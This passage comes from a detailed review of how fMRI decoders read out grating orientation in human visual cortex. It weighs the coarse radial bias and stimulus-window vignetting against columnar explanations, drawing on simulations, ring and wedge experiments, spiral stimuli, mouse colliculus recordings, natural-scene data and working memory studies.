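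Both features had large-scale patterns. Orientation again showed the radial bias, and eye preference depended on whether the stimulus fell on the nasal half of the retina (nearer the nose) or the temporal half (nearer the temple). Averaging voxels by visual-field angle preserved orientation decoding better than averaging them at random, both in V1, as Freeman and colleagues had found, and in V2 and V3. Grouping voxels by the half of the visual field they covered had the same advantage for decoding which eye was stimulated. The patterns in V2 and V3 also resembled those in V1, which suggests that the later areas inherit them. Since decoding worked equally well where the relevant columns are missing, those columns cannot account for most of its accuracy. They could still have made a small, undetected contribution in V1, because a nonsignificant difference does not prove equality.

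The evidence suggests that most of the signal at ordinary resolutions comes from a coarse source, with some contribution from finer structure. Freeman and colleagues correctly identified the main source, but they were wrong to say that they had excluded others. The uneven-sampling hypothesis remains a plausible explanation for a smaller part of the signal, and the best human evidence for it is Alink and colleagues' intermingled voxels.

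### What reanalysis can settle

Freeman and colleagues tried to prove that a pattern was both sufficient and necessary for decoding, and the dispute shows that necessity is harder to prove. To test sufficiency, a researcher keeps only the pattern and sees whether the decoder still works. If it clearly does, the result is hard to explain away. To test necessity, the researcher removes the pattern and measures the remaining accuracy. This almost never falls to chance, because the estimate of the pattern is never exact, so the conclusion depends on knowing the baseline, meaning the accuracy that would remain if the pattern were the only source. Even a slight mismatch between the signal assumed in this baseline and the real one, such as in the sharpness of a peak, can reverse the conclusion. Subtraction can also remove too much, because it takes out any part of an unrelated signal that happens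 to line up with the pattern.

In all of the human experiments with rotating gratings, the stripes appeared inside the same ring whatever their orientation. If the ring changes the response in a way that depends on the orientation of the stripes, that effect accompanies orientation on every trial, and better statistics cannot remove it. Kamitani and Tong chose their voxels with a smaller ring than the one that held the stripes, to avoid the edges, where they thought activity might carry information irrelevant to orientation. Freeman and colleagues blurred the edges for a similar reason and still found the map. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* nonetheless attributes most of the coarse bias in such experiments to vignetting, the change that a window makes to the orientation content of the pattern inside it.

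Sorting voxels by visual-field angle cannot distinguish an effect of the stimulus window from a true radial preference in the neurons. Both would follow the same map, so averaging by angle would preserve either one and subtraction would remove it. The analyses in this dispute could show that the decodable signal was at a coarse scale, but not whether orientation tuning had produced it.

The obstacle is the choice of stimuli, not the use of existing recordings. Roth and colleagues also reanalysed existing scans, but the participants had viewed many natural scenes, in which many orientations occur at many places within the same frame. This let the researchers model the effects of the frame and local orientation separately, and the coarse map they found was a radial bias throughout V1.

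## Simulations in which voxels have no orientation preference

If the edge of the ring can produce a radial map without any help from the neurons, the map should also appear in a visual cortex whose voxels have no preferred orientation. Nobody can scan such a cortex, but researchers can simulate one. They give every simulated voxel the same set of filters, covering all orientations equally, and add up the filters' responses. They then show the model the images that people saw in the scanner and check whether the summed responses still reveal the orientation of the stripes. (People who probe artificial networks sometimes use untrained networks for a similar purpose.)

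A voxel with no orientation preference responds equally to endless stripes of any orientation. The model contains no unevenly sampled columns and no neurons that favour radial stripes, so any orientation information a decoder extracts from it must come from another source.

### Carlson's ice-cube cortex

Carlson ran this test in 2014 using the "ice-cube" model of V1, a textbook simplification in which the cortex is a regular grid of identical blocks, each with one complete set of orientation columns. The simulated neurons were Gabor filters, small striped patches that fade out towards their edges. These are a standard approximation of a V1 neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus affects the neuron.

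The decoder could still identify a grating's orientation, using activity at the grating's edges. Kriegeskorte explains the result in a published review of *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, a paper that followed up Carlson's idea. The average response across all the filters was larger where the edge of the window ran at right angles to the stripes. In a ring, this happens on the left and right sides for horizontal stripes, and at the top and bottom for vertical stripes. Mapping the preferred orientation of each simulated voxel would therefore show a radial bias, although Carlson had built none into the model.

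Clifford and Mannion (2015), in *Orientation decoding*, challenged a different part of Carlson's results. They had recommended spirals as stimuli that would rule out the radial bias. A spiral crosses every line from the centre of gaze at the same angle, so two mirror-image spirals tilt equally far from the radial direction, on opposite sides. A voxel with a purely radial preference should respond equally to both. Carlson reported that the two spirals could also be decoded from the unbiased model's responses, which would have made spirals much less useful as a control.

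Clifford and Mannion showed mathematically that this should be impossible. A symmetry argument gives the idea. Reflecting the picture in the line that runs from the centre of gaze through the place a voxel responds to turns one spiral into the other and leaves the ring unchanged. A pool that weights all orientations equally responds identically to a picture and its mirror image, so it cannot distinguish the spirals. They attributed Carlson's success to slight biases in the filters that were introduced by their digital implementation and had nothing to do with the brain.

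The symmetry argument does not apply to gratings. Reflecting vertical stripes in a horizontal line gives vertical stripes again, so symmetry does not require a voxel to respond equally to vertical and horizontal gratings. But if Carlson's filters had hidden biases in one test, they might also have had them in the other. To establish the edge effect, someone had to reproduce it with filters free of such biases, and preferably explain it.

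### A model with evenly spaced filters

Zvi Roth, David Heeger and Elisha Merriam did both in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (2018). Their model uses the steerable pyramid, a standard method of splitting an image into channels. Each channel responds to one range of orientations and one range of spatial frequencies (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field). The model has six orientations and 15 frequency bands, each half an octave wide. At every location, it squares the responses of two filters whose stripes are offset from each other, then adds the squares. The sum, called the energy, barely depends on exactly where the light and dark bars fall.

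The filters cover orientation and frequency evenly. For any orientation and frequency, the squares of their tuning curves add up to one, so no orientation counts for more than another. Roth, Heeger and Merriam chose this design to exclude the kind of artefact that Clifford and Mannion had described. Models with four or more orientations gave similar results, so the outcome is also unlikely to depend on a quirk of the filters.

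They gave the model Freeman and colleagues' gratings, shown in a ring from 5° to 9° from the centre of gaze, with its edges blurred over 1°. To imitate a voxel, they took the frequency band with the strongest response and summed the energy at each location over all six orientations. The summed responses were largest for radial stripes, even though the sum gave every orientation equal weight. Subtracting the response to horizontal stripes from the response to vertical ones gave a positive difference near the vertical line through the centre of gaze and a negative difference near the horizontal line, as in the human map.

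### How the window changes the stripes

The cause is vignetting. Any picture is a sum of sine-wave gratings, called its Fourier components, each with its own orientation and frequency. An endless sine-wave grating has only one component, but cutting it off with a window adds others with nearby frequencies and orientations. The direction of this spread depends on the direction of the window's edge. Carter and Henning had already applied this principle to visual experiments in 1971.

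A hard-edged window *W* degrees wide spreads a grating's energy by about ±1/*W* cycles per degree, perpendicular to the window's edges. About 90% of the energy stays within those limits. Directly to the right of the centre of gaze, the ring is roughly a vertical strip 4° wide, so the horizontal spread there is about ±0.25 cycles per degree.

Suppose the stripes have a frequency of 0.5 cycles per degree. One can describe any component by two numbers, *f_x* for how fast the brightness changes from left to right and *f_y* for how fast it changes from top to bottom. Its overall frequency is √(*f_x*² + *f_y*²). The strip changes *f_x* and leaves *f_y* alone, which affects the two gratings very differently:

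- Vertical stripes start at *f_x* = 0.5 and *f_y* = 0. After the spread, *f_x* runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and so does the overall frequency. The components are all still vertical, but some are much coarser or finer than the original stripes.
- Horizontal stripes start at *f_x* = 0 and *f_y* = 0.5. After the spread, *f_x* runs from −0.25 to 0.25. The overall frequency reaches only √(0.25² + 0.5²), or about 0.56, but the components tilt by up to 27° in either direction.

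A frequency band half an octave wide and centred on 0.5 extends from about 0.42 to 0.59. The main spread of the horizontal grating stays inside this band, while that of the vertical grating extends past both ends. A filter that passed everything inside the band and nothing outside it would keep about 91% of the horizontal grating's energy, summed across the strip, but only about 61% of the vertical grating's.

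The tilt does not reduce the voxel's response to the horizontal grating, because the voxel sums over all orientations and some filter in the pool responds to each tilted component. The pooled response is therefore larger for horizontal stripes, which are radial at that location. At the top of the ring the edges are horizontal, so by the same calculation the response is larger for vertical stripes.

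The calculation also shows that the effect depends on voxels preferring certain frequencies. The window leaves both gratings with the same total energy, so a voxel that weighted all frequencies equally would respond equally to both when summed across the strip. The 2018 model used a single frequency band, but a real voxel contains neurons with a range of preferred frequencies. This should weaken the imbalance, though it would disappear only if the neurons covered the gratings' whole spread of frequencies evenly.

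Kay, another of the paper's reviewers, asked whether any single filter would respond more when the edge was perpendicular to its preferred stripes. Roth, Heeger and Merriam replied that this depends on the filter. If a neuron has narrow orientation tuning and broad frequency tuning, a change in orientation reduces its response more than a change in frequency does, so it responds more when the edge is parallel to the stripes. A neuron with broad orientation tuning and narrow frequency tuning responds more when the edge is perpendicular. A voxel that sums over all orientations is an extreme case of the second type, because it responds to every orientation.

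### Why blurring the edge doesn't help

The derivation does not require an edge, because any change in contrast across the image adds components to the stripes. Freeman and colleagues still found their map with blurred edges, and they could reasonably take this as evidence that the edge was not responsible, but a blurred edge is still a change in contrast.

A window with no edge makes this clear. Suppose the contrast of the stripes varies from left to right as a sine wave that repeats every 4° (0.25 cycles per degree). Multiplying two sine waves produces two waves, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. Vertical stripes of 0.5 cycles per degree therefore become components of 0.25 and 0.75 cycles per degree, and horizontal stripes become two components of 0.56 cycles per degree, tilted 27° to either side. These are the limits of the spread in the hard-edged strip, even though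 the contrast now changes as smoothly as possible.

Roth, Heeger and Merriam found in simulations that smooth and hard-edged contrast patterns produced similar orientation biases. They conclude that blurring an edge only spreads the effect over a larger part of the visual field.

The simulations also gave a prediction that a true radial preference would not. When the researchers divided the stripes into concentric rings, the model responded most strongly to radial orientations. When they divided the stripes into wedges, whose edges point towards the centre of gaze, it responded most strongly to stripes at right angles to those edges, which run around the centre. The scanning experiments in the same paper were based on this prediction.

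### Neurons without orientation tuning

Outside V1, the evidence that neurons are tuned to orientation at all may depend on showing stimuli in a window. For example, the lateral geniculate nucleus relays signals from the retina to V1, where orientation selectivity first arises according to the classic account. In 2015, Ling and colleagues decoded orientation from fMRI scans of this nucleus in humans, which suggested that its neurons are also tuned to orientation. But they showed the gratings in a ring, so Roth, Heeger and Merriam suggest that the signal could reflect vignetting instead.

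They raise the same doubt about recordings from mice, in which the grating filled a screen 75° across. The edge of the screen still acts as a window on the grating, and many receptive fields may have overlapped it, because receptive fields in mice are at least ten times larger than in primates.

*Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* (Kuo, Gardner and Merriam, 2025) applies this reasoning in detail to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives direct input from the retina. An earlier study had used calcium imaging, which shows the activity of neurons through a fluorescent signal, and found an orientation map there that changed with the size, shape and stripe width of the stimulus. The neurons seemed to change their tuning from one stimulus to the next.

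Kuo and colleagues simulated neurons that each had a circular receptive field with an opposing centre and surround, and so preferred certain spatial frequencies but no orientation. They presented the model with gratings in circles with radii of 20°, 30° and 40°, in a square and in a diamond. Neurons along the border of the stimulus responded most strongly to stripes perpendicular to the nearest edge, and those near the middle showed no preference. The simulated maps of orientation preference resembled the recorded ones, except that the recorded preferences along the diamond's edges were more scattered.

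The model also accounted for a reversal in the mouse neurons' preference. Neurons near the border preferred stripes perpendicular to the edge at 0.04 and 0.08 cycles per degree, but parallel to it at 0.32 cycles per degree. The earlier calculation shows how this can happen if the 4° strip and the frequency band of 0.42 to 0.59 cycles per degree stay the same, but the stripes are finer, at 0.7 cycles per degree, which is above the band. The energy of vertical stripes now spreads from 0.45 to 0.95, so some of it falls within the band. The energy of horizontal stripes spreads only upwards, from 0.7 to about 0.74, and stays outside the band. The preference at the vertical edge therefore switches from horizontal to vertical.

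Kuo and colleagues chose by eye the receptive-field settings that best matched the recordings, so the close resemblance at any one frequency is weak evidence. The reversal is more convincing, because it appeared at high frequencies with every centre-surround receptive field they tried. Receptive fields without a surround, which respond to patterns however coarse, produced no maps of the perpendicular kind. The model did not fully match the recordings at 0.16 cycles per degree, where it had already switched cleanly to parallel stripes but the recordings showed a messy mixture.

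Recordings from 53 individual neurons showed that the explanation fits most cells but not all. Most preferred vertical stripes in a horizontal window and horizontal stripes in a vertical one, and their preferences were random when there was no window. Model neurons with circular receptive fields reproduced this. But some neurons largely kept their preference regardless of the window, and Kuo and colleagues could match these only with elongated receptive fields like those in V1. They think the colliculus probably contains a minority of neurons with genuine orientation tuning.

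In the 2018 reviews, Kay thought it unclear whether researchers needed to reinterpret recordings from single neurons, while Roth, Heeger and Merriam insisted that vignetting could affect any measurement of orientation tuning. Kuo and colleagues' simulations help with this disagreement. The stimulus window had little influence on the preferences of individual V1-like neurons, but the bias perpendicular to the edge reappeared when the researchers averaged many such neurons with random preferences. Vignetting therefore seems most likely to mislead when the neurons have little tuning of their own or when the measurement pools neurons with different tuning, as every fMRI voxel does.

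### Other sources of the same map

A decoder trained on these models' responses would pass both held-out testing and a permutation test. The simulations show that orientation can be decoded from voxels, or even neurons, that have no orientation preference. Decoders of human V1 may still rely on something other than vignetting, because other mechanisms predict the same radial map for stripes in a ring.

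Roth, Heeger and Merriam discuss two other mechanisms that could produce an orientation bias. One is a gain map, in which neurons that prefer radial stripes are more numerous or respond more strongly than others at the same location. The other is uneven suppression from the surroundings. Stripes outside a V1 neuron's receptive field weaken its response, and for many neurons this effect is strongest at the two ends of the receptive field along the preferred orientation. If the stimulus stops at an edge perpendicular to the preferred stripes, one of those ends has no stimulus beyond it and the neuron is suppressed less. Neurons that prefer radial stripes would therefore respond more at the edge of a ring. They deliberately left both mechanisms out of the model to be sure what caused its bias, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much either contributes in a real brain.

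The strength of vignetting also depends on the stimulus. Kriegeskorte noted in his review that Freeman and colleagues used a narrow ring, no part of which was far from an edge. Kamitani and Tong's ring extended from 1.5° to 10°, and receptive fields are smaller near the centre of gaze, so its interior may have been free of the effect. By the 1/*W* rule, a window 8.5° wide spreads the energy by only about ±0.12 cycles per degree, less than half as much as one 4° wide. Roth, Heeger and Merriam answered that voxels often respond weakly to stimuli far from the centre of their receptive fields, and that a decoder may use these responses. Experimenters cannot safely select voxels that don't respond to the edge, because a response may be present but undetected. This is a fair warning about such experiments, but it is not evidence that the edge supplied the signal in Kamitani and Tong's data.

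Kriegeskorte cites two fMRI studies in which decoders distinguished clockwise from counterclockwise spirals. Clifford and Mannion proved that neither an unbiased pool of filters nor a radial preference can support this, so human visual cortex must have some other orientation bias. One candidate is a general preference for vertical stripes, though researchers dispute whether it is enough to explain the results.

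Vignetting weakens one piece of evidence for columns, the intermingled voxels with opposite preferences that Alink and colleagues found. Their stimulus had edges that pointed towards the centre of gaze, in addition to the usual inner and outer circles. Roth, Heeger and Merriam argue that these edges should produce a mixture of radial preferences and preferences at right angles to them, which is what Alink and colleagues reported. Kriegeskorte agreed that the reasoning made sense and suggested simulating the effect with the original stimuli to see how strong it was. Unless such a simulation shows that the effect is too weak or has the wrong spatial pattern, the intermingled voxels are less persuasive evidence for columns than they first appear.

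During the review, Roth, Heeger and Merriam wrote that vignetting was probably the only source of orientation information in ordinary fMRI scans. The radial bias that Roth and colleagues later found with natural scenes counts against this. Kuo and colleagues say that such biases account for a small proportion of the variance in fMRI responses, and they still regard vignetting as the main cause of the orientation preferences measured with gratings.

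## Experiments that change the stimulus

In simulations of V1, the orientation that a voxel appears to prefer depends on the window around the stripes. If this is also true in real brains, changing the window should change the preference, whereas a preference that comes from the neurons themselves should stay the same. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same stripes in different windows. Others have replaced the stripes with spirals, patchworks or photographs, which cancel out a suspected bias or let a model account for it.

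### Stripes divided into rings and wedges

Roth, Heeger and Merriam scanned 13 people, five in a 3-tesla scanner and eight in a 7-tesla scanner, whose stronger magnet allows smaller voxels. The stripes extended from less than 1° to about 9° from the centre of gaze. A fixed pattern divided them into concentric rings in half of the runs, and another divided them into pie-slice wedges in the other half.

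The stripes turned through 16 orientations, as in Freeman and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers found each voxel's preferred orientation in the same way. The rings or wedges did not change during a run, so they could not by themselves make the response rise and fall. Participants had to judge which of two brief dimmings of a small central cross was darker, a task meant to keep their gaze steady and their attention off the stripes.

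The results matched the model's prediction. Voxels tended to prefer stripes pointing towards the centre of gaze when the stimulus used rings, and stripes at right angles to that direction when it used wedges. For example, a voxel that responded to the area directly above the centre of gaze would typically prefer vertical stripes with rings and horizontal stripes with wedges. The reversal appeared in both scanners, and it made little difference whether the rings and wedges had hard edges or faded smoothly into each other.

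Roth, Heeger and Merriam then trained a decoder to choose among the 16 orientations. When they trained and tested it on the same pattern, it performed well above chance. When they trained it on rings and tested it on wedges, or the reverse, its accuracy fell below chance (*p* < .0001). They then shifted the orientation labels of the wedge data by 90°, so that vertical stripes counted as horizontal. With the shifted labels, the decoder was almost as accurate across patterns as it had been within each one.

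Chance accuracy, about one in 16, would have been hard to interpret. It could have meant that the responses to the wedges were too weak to decode, or that they had nothing in common with the responses to the rings. Accuracy can be reliably below chance only if the responses contain information about orientation and the decoder matches it to the wrong labels, which here were 90° from the correct ones.

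Below-chance transfer also indicates which of two influences is stronger. Take only vertical and horizontal stripes, and let *a* be the part of a voxel's preference for vertical that stays the same in both windows. Let *b* be the part that reverses. The voxel's response to vertical minus its response to horizontal is *a* + *b* with rings and *a* − *b* with wedges. If all voxels are equally noisy, a decoder trained on the rings gives each voxel a weight proportional to *a* + *b*. When it is tested on the wedges, the evidence for the correct answer, added up over voxels, is

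Σ(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = Σ*a*² − Σ*b*².

This is negative, and the decoder is usually wrong, when the reversing part is larger overall. The window's effect was therefore larger than any preference that survived the change of window, but some preference may have survived.

Transfer with shifted labels was slightly less accurate than decoding within one pattern (*p* = .046), so part of the orientation preference probably did not reverse between patterns. Roth, Heeger and Merriam point out that the stripes had the same inner and outer borders in both conditions. Those borders should produce a radial preference that does not reverse, which may explain the small drop in accuracy. Roth and colleagues accept that some orientation information unrelated to the window could also explain it.

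They were less successful at predicting the orientation preferences of individual voxels. In a separate session, they measured each voxel's population receptive field, the part of the visual field that drives its response, and used it to calculate the orientation the voxel should prefer under the model. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was 0.26 for rings and 0.20 for wedges. Both correlations were highly significant, and the researchers attributed their modest size to measurement error, imperfect alignment between scanning sessions and the simplicity of the model.

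The reviewers were wary of these correlations. De Lange asked how Roth, Heeger and Merriam could justify calling vignetting "a primary source" of the coarse bias, and they removed the sentence. Kriegeskorte objected that even a terrible model can explain a tiny share of the variance with high statistical significance. He wanted a comparison with other models or a noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach with data this noisy. Without either, the correlations do not show how much of each voxel's preference the model accounts for. The transfer results are much better evidence because they show that the pattern across V1 reversed as predicted.

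Windows also affect the tuning of single neurons. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* reports recordings from 363 neurons in six mice. When the grating had an edge, neurons with receptive fields at that edge responded more strongly and became more selective for orientation. The researchers linked this to salience, because an edge stands out from its surroundings. Kuo and colleagues' simulated neurons showed similar tuning simply because they preferred certain spatial frequencies, so salience may not be needed to explain the effect.

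Motion decoding has a similar problem. Wang, Merriam and colleagues (2014) found a coarse bias towards motion inward from the edge of the window. They concluded that this bias and the accuracy of motion decoding depend little, if at all, on columns of direction-selective neurons.

### Spirals and a reply to them

Spirals provide a different kind of test. Clifford and Mannion showed that neither a purely radial preference nor vignetting at the edge of a plain ring can distinguish two mirror-image spirals. A decoder that tells them apart must therefore be using something else.

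In *Discrimination of the local orientation structure of spiral Glass patterns*, Mannion, McDonald and Clifford (2009) used two spiral Glass patterns, which are made of many pairs of dots. The alignment of the pairs gives each part of the image an orientation without continuous stripes. Activity in early visual cortex differed reliably between the two spirals. Researchers who favoured the columnar explanation could cite this as evidence that decoding did not need a radial map.

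Freeman, Heeger and Merriam replied in 2013 that another coarse bias could explain the result. They scanned three people who viewed gratings and spirals made of stripes. The radial bias was strongest far from the centre of gaze, while voxels nearer the centre tended to prefer orientations close to vertical.

A preference for vertical is enough to separate the spirals. Suppose one spiral is always tilted 45° anticlockwise from the radial direction and the other 45° clockwise. Along the diagonal from the upper right to the lower left of the visual field, the first spiral is vertical and the second horizontal. Along the other diagonal, the reverse is true. Voxels that all prefer vertical will therefore respond more to the first spiral in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, and more to the second in the other two. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam found spiral preferences organised at the scale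 of whole quadrants.

They also predicted each voxel's spiral preference from its responses to gratings and its location in the visual field. This alone doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a voxel with a chance excess of vertical columns would also respond more to whichever spiral was vertical at its location. The organisation by quadrant is better evidence for a coarse source, because chance differences between voxels would not follow the visual field.

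Roth, Heeger and Merriam tested the columnar explanation more directly by moving the scanner's slices by 1 mm, half the width of a voxel, and decoding across the two positions. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy without the shift. They argue that the shift should have eliminated any information from columns, but this is too strong, because a voxel moved by half its width still contains half of the same tissue. If its preference came from independent chance imbalances, its old and new preferences would still correlate at about 0.5, so decoding should have become worse but not necessarily failed. That they found no detectable drop is therefore evidence against a mainly columnar signal, though only two people took part in this test.

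In his commentary on the experiment, *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*, Maloney (2015) accepted that the coarse biases appeared sufficient for decoding but left open whether they were necessary. The spiral results rule out a purely radial source, and Freeman, Heeger and Merriam showed only that the additional source could also be coarse.

### Swapping patches between stimuli

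Ordinary gratings that lean left differ from those that lean right in overall appearance as well as local orientation. Higher visual areas that process overall shape might send signals back to V1, or attention might spread along the stripes. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues designed the stimuli for *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (2013) to reduce the difference in overall appearance.

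They started with two gratings, tilted 45° to either side of vertical, and two mirror-image spirals. Each filled a ring from 1.5° to about 7° from the centre of gaze. They divided the ring into 36 tiles, using 12 wedges and three concentric bands, and swapped every other tile between the two images in each pair. The two images in each new pair still had opposite orientations at every location, but they looked like similar patchworks. When thirteen other people arranged the images by visual similarity, they placed the images in each patchwork pair closer together than those in the original pairs.

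The researchers scanned 18 people using 2 mm voxels and trained a decoder to distinguish the members of each pair, with chance accuracy at 50%. They also measured how strongly the average responses of the 36 corresponding patches of V1 showed a radial preference for gratings or a vertical preference for spirals.

| Stimulus pair | Decoding accuracy in V1 | Strength of the coarse preference |
|---|---|---|
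| Gratings | 77% | ±0.025% signal change |
| Spirals | 69% | ±0.021% |
| Patch-swapped gratings | 64% | ±0.0028% |
| Patch-swapped spirals | 62% | ±0.0018% |

Even the largest coarse preference was tiny compared with the overall response to the stimuli, which was about 2%. The decoder still performed above chance on all four pairs, so decoding did not require a difference in overall form. But swapping the patches made the coarse preferences about ten times weaker. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues suggested that overall form contributes to the coarse map, perhaps through feedback from higher areas.

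They considered less interesting explanations for the weaker map. Small eye movements would blur the boundaries between tiles and mix responses to opposite orientations. Errors in matching patches of V1 to tiles would have a similar effect. Excluding the patches with the smallest differences between stimuli, which were the most likely to be mismatched, did not strengthen the coarse map.

Vignetting could also explain this result. In a patchwork, the stripes stop or change direction at every tile border, so each tile has its own window. Its curved borders should favour radial stripes, and its straight borders should favour stripes at right angles to them. These two effects would partly cancel when averaged over a tile. The original stimuli also had thin grey lines between tiles, but the stripes continued in much the same direction across them, so the borders probably had less effect.

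For the same reason, successful decoding of the patchworks is not clear evidence for columns. The symmetry argument for spirals holds only if reflecting the window across the radial line through a voxel's location leaves the window unchanged. A plain ring meets this condition everywhere, but a ring with 12 straight dividing lines meets it only for voxels on one of those lines or midway between two of them. Elsewhere, a voxel with no orientation preference could respond differently to the two spirals. Running the stimuli through an unbiased model would show whether the difference is large enough to support decoding.

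The decoder performed best on activity patterns filtered to a scale of about 5 mm, with accuracy above 80% for gratings and around 70% for the other stimuli. This scale is much coarser than a column but much finer than a map of the whole of V1. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues said it remained open whether they had detected structure smaller than a voxel, because answering that would require relating neuronal patterns at that scale to the scan without interference from larger ones.

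### Voxels away from the edge

Carlson had proposed that the edge of the stimulus supplies the signal. If so, decoding should work best in voxels that respond to the edge. He and his colleagues tested this prediction in *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding* (Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues, 2017). They measured each voxel's receptive field and mapped the decoder's performance across a large ring of stripes.

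Wardle and colleagues could decode orientation throughout the ring. Accuracy was highest for voxels near the inner edge, without the second peak at the outer edge that the edge explanation had predicted. The voxels with the largest decoder weights did not cluster at the edges either. The researchers concluded that decoding probably does not require edge-related activity.

Roth, Heeger and Merriam told the reviewers that their own results completely contradicted this. Weak responses to a distant edge, which they had also suggested for Kamitani and Tong's wide ring, could explain why orientation was decodable in the middle of the ring, but not why there was no peak at the outer edge, where vignetting should have a strong effect. Measurements there may have been poorer, because V1 has less cortex for each degree of the visual field farther from the centre of gaze. Unless this hid the peak, the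 edge cannot be the only source of the orientation signal.

The two experiments may conflict less than this exchange suggests. Roth, Heeger and Merriam filled the stimulus with borders, which maximized the influence of vignetting, while Wardle and colleagues used a large ring with an extensive interior. Vignetting could therefore be the main source of orientation information in the first experiment and only one of several in the second.

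Cichy, Ramirez and Pantazis (2015) found evidence for another source using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head. Their five experiments, described in *Can visual information encoded in cortical columns be decoded from magnetoencephalography data in humans?*, controlled for edge interactions, the over-representation of some orientations, and overall form. Orientation information was present about 50 ms after the stimulus appeared. MEG can detect such an early signal because it tracks activity by the millisecond, whereas the blood response that fMRI measures takes seconds. The early timing makes the signal difficult to attribute to slow feedback. The result does not show that fMRI decoders use the same information, because the two methods pool neural activity in different ways.

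### Orientation tuning in responses to photographs

With photographs, researchers can account for the window instead of trying to remove it. Roth and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains 7-tesla scans with 1.8 mm voxels. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions.

The researchers passed every photograph through the same kind of evenly spaced filters that they had used to simulate vignetting. For each voxel, they calculated the energy *E_fo* within its receptive field in every frequency band *f* and orientation *o*. They then fitted two models to the voxel's responses:

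- The simpler model added up the energy over all orientations and gave each frequency band one weight, so the predicted response was *c* + Σ_f *w_f* (Σ_o *E_fo*).
- The fuller model gave every combination of frequency and orientation its own weight, so the predicted response was *c* + Σ_f Σ_o *w_fo* *E_fo*.

The simpler model has no orientation preference but can still reproduce vignetting, because vignetting arises from frequency preferences. If voxels have orientation preferences of their own, the fuller model should predict their responses better.

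On average, the fuller model explained 3.11% of the variance in responses to photographs held out from fitting, barely more than the simpler model's 3.10%. The simpler model had a slightly higher median, at 2.12% against 2.04%. From these figures alone, one might conclude that V1 voxels have no detectable orientation preference.

The averages are misleading because the fuller model has 57 parameters for each voxel and the simpler one has 8. In a noisy voxel, the extra parameters mostly fit noise, which worsens predictions for new photographs. Orientation tuning can improve predictions only where the data are good enough to estimate it. Roth and colleagues estimated the quality of each voxel's data from the separate scans that located its receptive field. The fuller model's advantage increased with data quality (*r* = 0.24), so losses in noisy voxels had cancelled gains in voxels with better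 data.

The weights also had a clear spatial pattern. When the researchers calculated which grating would produce the strongest response in each voxel, the preferred orientation changed smoothly across the visual field and was roughly radial. It matched a perfect radial map most closely between 2° and 4° from the centre of gaze. Fitting noise would not have produced such a map, and random sampling of columns would have scattered the preferences.

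Roth and colleagues subtracted everything the simpler model could explain and fitted the fuller model to what remained. The map was almost unchanged. When they instead fitted the fuller model to the simpler model's predictions, the map was random. They took this as evidence that the original map did not come from vignetting.

This check adds less than it seems to, because the map would have remained even if it came from an effect of the frame that the simpler model did not capture. The simpler model amounts to the fuller one with equal weights for all orientations in a frequency band. The researchers fitted both by ordinary least squares, without a penalty on large weights. Subtracting the simpler model's predictions therefore lowers all the orientation weights in a band by the same amount. The differences between those weights, which determine the preferred orientation, stay the same.

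The shape of the map is a better argument. The photographs were squares 8.4° wide, so vignetting should favour horizontal orientations at the left and right edges and vertical ones at the top and bottom. Roth and colleagues compared their results with the map this predicts, in which every voxel prefers horizontal or vertical, whichever axis is nearer. At diagonal locations, where this map differs most from a radial one, the measured preferences were significantly closer to radial, which would not be expected from the square frame alone.

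The frame may still have some influence, because the radial preference was strongest near the horizontal and vertical axes, where a square frame would reinforce it. Roth and colleagues think this variation reflects the visual system itself. They acknowledge that how a model scales its filter responses could affect the estimated size of vignetting, but think this is unlikely to change their main result.

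Roth and colleagues also mention earlier work on natural images in which adding orientation tuning to a model did not improve decoding beyond what frequency tuning achieved. This agrees with the nearly equal average fits. V1 voxels can prefer certain orientations even if that preference adds little to predicting their responses to a photograph or identifying which photograph was seen. They did not train a decoder, so their map doesn't show how much it contributes to decoding when people view gratings.

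### Stripes held in memory

Decoders can identify the orientation of stripes that a person is remembering but no longer sees. Many researchers took this to mean that visual cortex represents what people remember in the same form as what they see. In *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* (2024), Duan and Curtis tested this idea with the ring and wedge patterns.

Sixteen people viewed a striped pattern for 1.5 seconds, remembered its orientation for 12 seconds, and then rotated a new pattern to match. In a separate task, they saw the same pattern twice and judged which presentation had higher contrast, so they had no reason to remember the orientation. The stripes were close to 15°, 75° or 135° from vertical, so chance accuracy was one third.

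While people were looking at the patterns, decoders for V1, V2 and V3 worked when trained and tested on the same kind of pattern, rings or wedges, but not when trained on one and tested on the other. This agrees with the 2018 experiment. During the second half of the memory delay, however, a decoder for these areas trained on remembered stripes that had appeared in rings could identify remembered stripes that had appeared in wedges, and the reverse. The same happened in parts of parietal and frontal cortex.

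Duan and Curtis drew the activity as a picture to find out what had changed. They could not relabel the data to do this, because a 90° shift would place each of the three orientations midway between the other two. To make the picture, they represented each voxel's receptive field as a blurred spot, weighted the spot by the voxel's response, and added up the spots from all voxels in an area. When people viewed stripes in rings, the picture showed a line through the centre of gaze at the angle of the stripes. When they viewed stripes in wedges, the line in V1 and V2 was perpendicular to the stripes. During the memory delay, the line matched the remembered orientation whichever pattern the person had seen.

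Duan and Curtis conclude that people had converted the pattern into something like a single line. Signals from higher areas may instead have reactivated V1 neurons that preferred the remembered orientation. If V1 has a genuine radial map, these neurons would produce the most activity along the line at that angle, and the picture would look much the same. Either way, the remembered activity was not a weaker copy of the response to the original stimulus, because a copy would have preserved the difference between rings and wedges.

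Decoding within one kind of pattern worked in both tasks, so it would have missed this difference. A decoder that Duan and Curtis trained on people viewing stripes in rings could identify remembered orientations in early visual cortex, but one trained on stripes in wedges could not. An experimenter who used only ordinary gratings in a circular window, which also produce a radial bias, might have taken the successful transfer from seeing to remembering as evidence that both use the same code.

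### Scans that approach the size of a column

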